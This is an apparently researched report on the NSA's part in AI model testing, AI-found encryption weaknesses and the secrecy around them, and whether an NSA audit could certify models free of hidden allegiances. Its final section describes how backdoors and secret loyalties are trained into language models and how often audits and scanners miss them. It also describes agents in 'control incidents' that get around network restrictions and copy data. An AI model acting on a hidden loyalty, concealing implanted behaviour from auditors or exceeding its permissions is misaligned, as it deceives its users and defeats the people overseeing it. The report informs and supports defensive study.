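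Protecting against the new attack would require a second post-quantum method with different mathematics. CIRG encourages such hybrids and urges NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if they are less efficient. NIST had already chosen one, HQC, as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM (Help Net Security's *NIST selects HQC as backup algorithm for post-quantum encryption*), but has not finished the standard. The Dutch government's list also includes FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

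CIRG also advised users to choose the highest security level their systems can support, which the NSA already requires for National Security Systems. It wanted the move to post-quantum encryption to continue, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. On 3 December, NIST (2026) agreed, writing that it "remains confident" in its standards and that organisations should speed up the move.

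Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that some unpublished weaknesses they had found in encryption now in use were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect NIST's new standards. If those weaknesses turn out to include elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve half of today's hybrids will add less protection, but a properly built hybrid will still be at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone.

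## The AI Security Center and the NSA's role in testing AI models

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI systems from foreign attackers. Since June 2026 the agency has also had a leading role in testing new models, and its director decides how good at hacking a model must be before the government gives it special attention. The tests are secret, but all the public information about them concerns hacking, not whether models have hidden allegiances. The NSA also uses some of the models it tests, for both its offensive and defensive missions.

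### What the centre does

General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reports that the centre followed an internal study and combined AI security work from across the agency. It was set up to understand threats to AI and to help supply more secure AI for National Security Systems and defence contractors.

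The AI Security Center belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's link to industry, so it is part of the agency's defensive side. The NSA says the centre's goal is to defend "the Nation's AI through Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other parts of the government. For example, if the agency's spies learned that a foreign intelligence service planned to steal a model, the centre could warn the company that built it.

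The reorganisation that Matishak described could change this arrangement. If the AI Security Center moved into General Rudd's new mission centre for AI, its staff would probably share a chief with people who use AI for spying, much as the agency's other defenders did after 2016.

By November 2026 the NSA was calling the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The center does not appear to have gained new duties with the name.

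Most of the centre's visible work is security advice, which it usually publishes with other agencies. Its first guide, in April 2024, was for organisations that install AI systems built by someone else. It recommended checking a model's digital signature and checksum, which confirm that the file came from the stated supplier and that nobody has altered it since. These checks cannot reveal an allegiance that was already in the model when the supplier signed it. Another guide, in May 2025, covered training data, including the risk that an attacker will "poison" a model by slipping harmful examples into that data.

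In October, the NSA (2026) released a guide to "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. An agent might get around network restrictions, copy sensitive data to another system or exploit a flaw to break into one. The guide gives organisations that test AI ten practices for detecting, containing and reporting these incidents. A model acting on a hidden allegiance could cause such an incident, and good records might help investigators recognise the cause. But a model that merely slanted its advice would break no network rule, and its users might never notice anything to investigate.

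### Whether its definition covers hidden allegiance

The NSA defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model learns the wrong thing if someone poisons its training data. It does the wrong thing if, for example, a hidden instruction on a web page causes it to send a file to a stranger. It reveals the wrong thing if a user can get it to repeat secrets.

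A hidden allegiance fits this definition well. Suppose a foreign agent poisons a model's training data so that the model recommends weak security settings to American defence contractors and sound ones to everyone else. The model has learned the wrong thing and does the wrong thing whenever a contractor asks for help.

The definition is less useful when the allegiance comes from the people who own the model. If a company's executives secretly trained it to favour them, users would be just as badly off as in the first case, even though nobody had attacked the system and it had learned exactly what its makers intended. The centre could call this "the wrong thing" too, but its public description is about adversaries who attack American AI, and its main source of information is foreign intelligence. Its position would be even more awkward if another part of the American government had asked for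 the allegiance, because the centre would have to expose its own government.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In October 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI gave the centre its first known testing task. It had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. The NSA had a specialist role in a mainly civilian programme. The main contact for companies that volunteered their models was NIST's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body that the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

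President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a much larger part. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, told three departments to design a testing scheme within 60 days: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the director of NIST but did not need his agreement. The scheme has five parts:

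1. The departments develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". He consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on this list.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation.
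4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

The order is not entirely clear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* assumes he does both, which seems the most natural reading.

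A company that planned to give a new model to several banks on 1 May could let the government start testing it on 1 April. The 30 days come before this limited release, not before the public launch, which might be months later. The company could also refuse to take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The director can therefore put a model in a special category, but the order gives him no power to keep it off the market.

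The administration announced on 3 August that the tests were ready. Rozen noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are the easiest for a third party to tamper with and pass on, but they are also the easiest for independent researchers to examine, so users depend less on the government to test them.

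### Hacking ability is not loyalty

The benchmark measures a model's hacking ability and does not test whether the model is secretly loyal to someone. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests gauge models' offensive abilities before wider release. The tasks are secret, but hacking benchmarks typically ask a model to find flaws in programs or break into practice networks, and count how often it succeeds. Two models could each complete 80 out of 100 tasks even if one secretly served its developer's chief executive, and their results would look the same unless a task happened to trigger that loyalty. A low score would not rule out a secret loyalty either, because a model can give users biased advice without any hacking skill.

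No public law or directive is known to require the NSA to look for behaviour that someone has implanted in an AI model, though several address related subjects.

| Measure | What it asks for | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI (2024) | Classified tests of how far models could help with cyberattacks | Concerns ability only |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 (2026) | A classified benchmark and threshold for hacking ability | Concerns ability only |
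| NSPM-12 (2026) | An NSA technical centre to evaluate and certify the security of National Security Systems | Could include AI models inside those systems |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | A security framework for AI that the Defense Department buys | Covers poisoned data and tampering, but the duty falls on the department |

The presidential memorandum NSPM-12 is the most promising basis for a duty to test AI models for hidden allegiances, because it already makes the NSA a certifier. If the armed forces put a model into a classified system, the agency's evaluators could reasonably treat a hidden allegiance as a security defect and test for it. But that would cover only the government's most sensitive systems, not the models that companies and the public use.

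In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to write the AI Security Center into law and have it develop guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems, including data poisoning. This guidance would help developers keep their models from acquiring an allegiance, but it would not require the NSA to inspect any models. The agency may not need a new law to begin inspections, since a company could invite it to examine a model.

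### Both missions in one model

The NSA has been trying out versions of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Current and former officials told the New York Times, in a report summarised by Defense One, that the agency uses Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and is evaluating how well the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

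The two tasks are technically nearly the same, since in both the model searches for a way into a network. Operators of an American network would close the gap it finds, but the NSA may want to use a gap in a Chinese one. A flaw in a product that both countries use would raise the equities problem. The officials described an evaluation, so their account is not evidence that the agency has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

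The results could also help Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones. General Rudd leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, which share resources and a campus at Fort Meade in Maryland. This makes it easy for them to work together, but the official who sets the threshold for AI models also commands two organisations that want to use those models for hacking.

The NSA obtained Mythos despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax some limits on military uses of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. The NSA got exceptions. Parts of the agency later lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, during a separate dispute over export controls, until the administration lifted the restrictions.

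Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that summer that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name any companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model for security tests. Kosiba said that humans would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

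The agency has plenty of other uses for the models. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up work that now takes days or weeks, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). In a June 2026 directive, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

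This makes the NSA a customer of the companies whose models it tests. Its hackers may be better judges of a model's hacking ability because they use such tools every day. This is the old argument for keeping attackers and defenders in the same agency. But a customer in a hurry has a reason to avoid findings that would delay delivery or annoy a supplier. The conflict is mild when the NSA tests hacking ability, because an agency that wants a hacking tool also wants it to score well. It would be more serious if the NSA had to report that a model its analysts relied on had a hidden allegiance.

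Early access could also give the agency a powerful hacking tool up to 30 days before the banks and power companies on the list of trusted partners get it. Section 3 makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, so a company could forbid the NSA to use its model for spying during the tests. The order does not specify those requirements, and the agreements are not public.

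### The civilian testers stop publishing

CAISI had looked likely to become the government's main tester. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a task force at CAISI would let officials from across the government test the models, including in classified settings. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". NIST later removed the press release about the agreements from its website.

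A week after Trump signed the executive order in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His *CAISI Letter*, released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), also praised CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in leading Chinese models.

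The pause outlasted the 60 days that the order allowed for designing the tests. In November an Associated Press investigation found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The White House had also asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It could still publish general advice, such as the October guide on control incidents that it helped the NSA write. But it had stopped publishing reports on particular models, which would have let buyers compare products and other researchers repeat the tests.

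The balance between the two agencies resembles their balance on encryption after 1989, when NIST was formally in charge of civilian standards but the NSA had most of the influence. This time, the president gave the NSA its authority in a published order, so the public at least knows who decides, though it cannot see how the NSA reaches its decisions.

### What outsiders can see

The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", so the benchmark itself was expected to be secret. The order does not describe the voluntary framework for dealing with developers as classified, but the White House has kept that secret too. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The companies being tested therefore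 knew more about the rules than the people who use their products. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued several agencies for information about the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which the AI commentator Gary Marcus judged to reveal the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

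The government may be doing more than the order describes. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), published by the news site Axios on 6 December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and asked companies to pause some research on encryption. VandeHei named neither the models nor his sources, and he attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so they may not have been the NSA's decisions. He called the policy "smart, proactive thinking".

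The NSA replied two days later that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". In the statement, quoted in Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), the agency said it was helping the laboratories defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. It did not deny examining unreleased models, and the quoted passages do not mention the reported rejections. An agency could hold back one dangerous model for a few weeks and still believe it was not slowing technology down.

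If VandeHei is right, a voluntary scheme has started to work like a licensing system. Section 3(c) would not necessarily prevent this, because officials can ask a company to wait and the company can agree. A company that sells to the government, or needs its approval to export, may find such a request hard to refuse. If officials can also privately ask for changes to an unreleased model, users cannot know whether they asked for a hidden allegiance. There is no evidence that anyone in the government has done so, but in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's influence on a product stayed hidden for years.

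### The reasons for secrecy, and a proposed check

Officials have explained little of this in public. Press reports linked the pause in CAISI's publications to national security and to carrying out the order, as Hsiao described in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). The order requires protection for developers' confidential information and intellectual property. The NSA also said in its December statement that foreign spies are targeting the laboratories' "models, research, and people".

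There are also good technical reasons to keep the tests and their results secret. If the government published its test questions, they would soon end up in training data, and models would score well without being better at hacking. The questions might rely on flaws or methods that the NSA uses in its own operations. A detailed report on an unreleased model could also help a foreign intelligence service identify which model was most worth stealing.

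These arguments justify hiding the test questions and the most sensitive results, but they are much weaker reasons to hide how many models the government has tested, how it chooses trusted partners or whether it has asked a company to delay a release. VandeHei, whose sources were evidently close to the process, could not say why the administration kept its closer supervision quiet.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the concentration of power in the NSA's director. It reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with "no outside validation" and nobody in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes two changes:

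- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. Their staff already have secure facilities, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision.
- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

The first proposal resembles the Skipjack review of 1993, in which outsiders with security clearances studied a secret design and published their conclusions. One improvement would be that the centres have permanent staff who could spend months on the work instead of a few days. The proposal would cause some delay, and the assessors would not be fully independent. They would have no financial stake in the developers' success, but the Defense Department pays for much of their work. One of the centres on the federation's list, the Institute for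 Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long done mathematical research for the NSA itself.

Such assessors could catch a badly designed hacking test or an inconsistent threshold, but they would find a hidden loyalty only if the government first added loyalty to the things it tests for.

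## The NSA and AI discoveries about encryption in 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. It did not say which methods were weak. According to press reports, the companies had been telling the agency about their progress since the summer, and officials had asked them to pause the research. The NSA has not said whether it made such a request.

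### From the summer to December

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked the encryption, but they thought they might with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did.

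*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that the agency had sent them proposed rules for future work. Under these rules, researchers might need government security clearances, ordinary customers would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get a "first look" at any important result. The New York Times and The Information had already reported parts of the story, but the outlets may have shared sources, so their reports may not independently confirm one another.

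| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies begin telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress | Unnamed sources |
| 1 October | The NSA urges a move to post-quantum encryption because of quantum computers | NSA press release |
| October | Anthropic puts its encryption research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's encryption research almost stops | Two unnamed sources |
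| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning and guidance | Published documents |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Published statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the proposed rules | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA responds to the reports | Statement to the press |

### What the NSA and the companies disclosed

In its December press release, the NSA wrote that "Frontier SI companies" (SI is the government's new term for AI) had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said the owners, operators and suppliers of National Security Systems should list every place where they rely on vulnerable methods, assess the risk and replace the most important ones first.

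The agency was especially concerned about firmware, the basic software built into a device. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, and the method for checking it may be impossible to change after purchase. Anyone who now buys a device that uses the old method may have to replace the whole device later.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that websites commonly rely on. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the guidance came a month before a 1 January deadline for national security systems.

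The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster. The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

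Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement confirms that the government had a say in what the public learned, but it doesn't mention a request to pause.

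*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about which methods are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

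Cryptographers call any attack that takes less effort than expected a "break", even if it is impractical. The best public method for breaking a 256-bit curve on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new method that took 2¹⁰⁰ would count as a break, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Schneier's report and the government's assurance could therefore both be true.

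P-256 is also one of the curves that the NSA generated in the 1990s. If the weakness affects only those curves, rather than every curve of that size, people will ask again how the agency chose their numbers. The companies have published nothing that shows which is the case.

NIST has been little help. Soghoian points out that NIST's 3 December statement named no algorithms and apparently dealt only with Anthropic's published lattice results, not the private discoveries. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

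### The NSA's response to the reports

In its statement of 8 December, the agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", Lotz reports. It claimed to be "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security" besides helping the laboratories guard against foreign spies. It added that this collaboration meant American companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

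The NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their encryption research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The published passages don't mention the proposed rules either. The agency did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for further comment, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

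The denial is too general to settle the matter, because the reports concerned a pause in one field of research, not in technology as a whole.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave better evidence on the record. According to Geo News, he said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work is done and "who sees what when". He did not say that the NSA had asked OpenAI to stop.

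Both companies have also restricted their models. Anthropic said its new safeguards cover research into new ways of breaking widely used encryption, and admitted they would sometimes block legitimate work (Dominican Republic Post's *US surveillance agency pledges to work with AI firms against foreign actors* (2026)). Neither company has said whether these restrictions were its own idea or the NSA's.

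### Why the government might have kept quiet

The months of silence could have protected users while they prepared to change their encryption. Announcing a mathematical weakness is in some ways riskier than announcing a software flaw, because replacing an encryption method everywhere takes years, and foreign mathematicians learn that there is a weakness to find. If the silence was meant to protect users, the people who knew about the weakness should have used the time to get important systems changed.

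There is some evidence that the NSA tried to hurry operators into post-quantum encryption without revealing the AI discoveries. On 1 October it urged them to make the switch and cited only the threat from quantum computers. But it was carrying out a presidential order from June and might well have given the same advice even without the discoveries. It also repeated a relaxed timetable that allowed older national security systems to stay in use until 2030 if they could not support the new methods.

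The companies' plans are evidence against this explanation. ML-KEM had been available since 2024, so nobody had to wait for a replacement. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce until 5 December that they were bringing their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They may have started earlier without saying so, but they had evidently not finished.

Waiting also did harm that a later upgrade cannot undo, because spies may already have recorded the traffic. A bank that would have changed its encryption in August, had it known, spent the autumn sending messages that an eavesdropper may eventually be able to decrypt.

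A second possible purpose was to keep the work from China. In that case, officials would have restricted access to the results and tried to limit new work that China could steal. Most of what is known fits this explanation. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research, and the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

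However, a pause protects secrets only by reducing how many there are to protect, and it does not slow China's own research. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, the pause could already have used up most of the American lead in this field.

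Officials might also have wanted to preserve an advantage for American codebreakers. If so, they would have delayed the warning as long as possible, kept it vague and tried to see new attacks before anyone else. The warning was vague, and the proposed "first look" would give the NSA early access to new attacks. But the agency's defensive teams would want that access as much as its codebreakers would, and Reuters' report does not say which group would get it.

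VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which would count against this motive. The guidance was also public, so foreign governments could read which methods to remove.

The warning may have done fairly little harm to the agency's codebreaking, though. A software patch can close off a target within days, but foreign ministries will need years to replace their encryption, and the traffic the NSA has already recorded will stay as weak as it was. The agency could therefore sincerely urge Americans to replace their encryption quickly and still expect to benefit from everyone who was slow to do so.

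Fear of theft explains the known facts best, and the December warning helped defenders. It is harder to tell whether anyone argued for keeping the weaknesses secret longer. Neither the NSA's press release nor the companies' statement mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which other departments would have had a vote.

### Responsible handling or regulation in secret

VandeHei likened the arrangement to secret regulation but approved of it. He reported that all three companies welcomed the NSA's warning and guidance, and argued that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to handle an encryption crisis. Ordinary users also needed few details to protect themselves. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the news a big deal but pointed out that better algorithms already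 existed. It advised users to keep their software up to date.

Soghoian thinks the secrecy itself caused harm, because people panic without solid information. He fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. But cryptographers who knew the facts could not correct the rumours because, as Soghoian understands it, they had promised to keep quiet.

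He also told Reuters that the attempt to control the research would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Foreign companies can continue the research. One of Reuters' sources warned that some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to share part of this concern, since they cited in their joint statement the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

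The legal basis for the proposed rules is unclear. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA can issue orders only for National Security Systems, and the Commerce Department has usually handled controls on encryption technology. The companies may still find it hard to refuse, because the NSA also has what Defense One calls a key role in the voluntary testing of their models.

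Withholding the attack methods was sensible, and security researchers routinely do so while others prepare a fix. The secrecy around the pause is much harder to defend. On 2 December the government could have announced that it had asked for a pause, and said how long it would last and who would review it, without revealing anything about the weaknesses. Researchers and Congress could then have debated whether the pause did more good than harm.

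### How long the NSA waited

If the NSA first learned of the problem from the companies, it warned the public within about six months. In the earlier cases with known dates, the delay was far longer.

| Weakness | When the NSA knew | Official warning or patch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | By February 2006 | September 2013, from NIST | More than 7 years |
| EternalBlue | By early 2012 | March 2017, from Microsoft | About 5 years or more |
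| Windows certificate flaw | Not public | January 2020, from Microsoft and the NSA | Unknown |
| Weaknesses found with AI | Summer 2026 or later, if the companies told it first | December 2026, from the NSA | Up to about 6 months |

The actual delay in 2026 may have been shorter. VandeHei describes the companies' summer reports as being about rapid progress. The specific weaknesses may have come later. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the dates that would settle this.

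The NSA also had less choice about when to speak. Several companies knew about the discoveries, and The Information had reported OpenAI's pause two days before the warning. With EternalBlue, too, the agency told Microsoft only after learning that somebody else might have the tool. The quicker warning in 2026 may therefore reflect how many people already knew rather than a change in the agency's priorities.

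Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and they could have found the weaknesses earlier. If they did so years ago, the public went years without a warning, and the NSA learned only that other people could find them too when the companies did so in 2026.

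## What an NSA certificate of no hidden allegiance would be worth

If the government asked the NSA to certify that AI models have no hidden allegiance, the agency would have to find any allegiance and then report it. Published tests often fail to find one. The NSA might do better because its spies could learn whom a model secretly serves, but its offensive mission would sometimes give it a reason not to report what it found.

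### How an allegiance gets into a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model's output resembles the training examples. If some of those examples favour a particular person or group, the model can learn to do the same. Nobody can yet read the weights the way a programmer reads code, so the people who install the model may not know it has this bias.

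An outsider could do this by putting slanted documents on websites that developers copy for training data. An employee could add examples from inside the company, perhaps for a foreign intelligence service, and a chief executive could order staff to do it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, retrain it and pass it on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that no single organisation can realistically check all the public data and ready-made models it depends on. The report sums up TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran to find hidden triggers in AI models.

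An implant is any hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model, and a hidden allegiance is one kind. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of implants from narrow to broad. A narrow implant has a fixed trigger and a fixed response, such as a phrase that makes the model write insecure code. A model with a broad implant works out for itself when and how it could help its beneficiary. If the beneficiary were a defence company, the model might praise the company's products to one official and leave a rival's bid out of a summary for another, and each answer could pass for an ordinary mistake.

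The harm from a hidden allegiance depends on how much work people hand over to models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites an argument by Davidson and colleagues that secret loyalties to the heads of institutions are a key risk factor for coups carried out with AI. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did much of their work and secretly answered to one leader, a coup would need far fewer people.

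Intent is hard to establish. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't prove anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models also pick up "natural trojans" by accident, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it. A model that learned mainly from one country's newspapers might favour that country's government in the same way. A test can reveal the slant, but the examiner would need training records or intelligence to tell whether somebody introduced it deliberately.

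### What audits find

In this field, an audit is a search for behaviour that a model's users don't know about. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover those objectives. The auditing teams could recover an objective with tools for examining a model's internal workings, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

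In a much larger trial, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

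The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, in which a second AI model wrote many different passages for the suspect to continue. Results varied widely with how the researchers had trained the suspects. The best tool succeeded about 87 percent of the time in the easiest group, but was hardly better than conversation in the hardest.

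A certifier could not count on a 58 percent success rate. The investigation started from the knowledge that every model had something hidden in it, whereas a certifier would not know whether there was anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues audited only models with an implant, so their success rates also don't show how often the investigator would flag a clean one. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might find more.

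Lamerton and Roger ran the experiment that most closely resembles a search for a hidden allegiance. They trained models of three sizes to serve one politician's interests under particular conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors could give the models questions or text but could not look inside them. They tried five techniques, making 30 attempts with each, and the researchers varied how much the auditors knew in advance.

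| What the auditor knew | Highest success rate of any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician whom the model serves | 17% |

Only knowing the politician's name helped the auditor, and for some other versions of the model, even an auditor who knew it succeeded in at most 3 percent of attempts.

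A technique with a low success rate per attempt can still be useful, because a computer can make thousands of attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 30 attempts have a 96 percent chance of at least one success. An examiner who has no particular beneficiary in mind could test a thousand possible ones, which would take 30,000 attempts with each technique.

But leading questions also produce false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the activating conditions, it drew out behaviour that looked loyal in 40 to 50 percent of its audits of the three main models, but also in 70 percent of its audits of a small model that nobody had tampered with.

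Other experiments suggest that an examiner should ask to see the model's written reasoning and its training data. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits that only questioned the model succeeded mostly when it mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of the training data, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely. A developer would have to hand over its training data for such a check, but Executive Order 14409 provides only for access to the model.

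Scanners for narrow implants do better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally under almost all conditions, so the company's scanner looks for three signs of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing them all. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers, and a broad allegiance may not have one.

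Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistical rule to identify part of the trigger phrase from a model's weights, without running the model. The rule worked in all 14 ordinary cases, which all involved small models. It failed on models that Khilar had trained to defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

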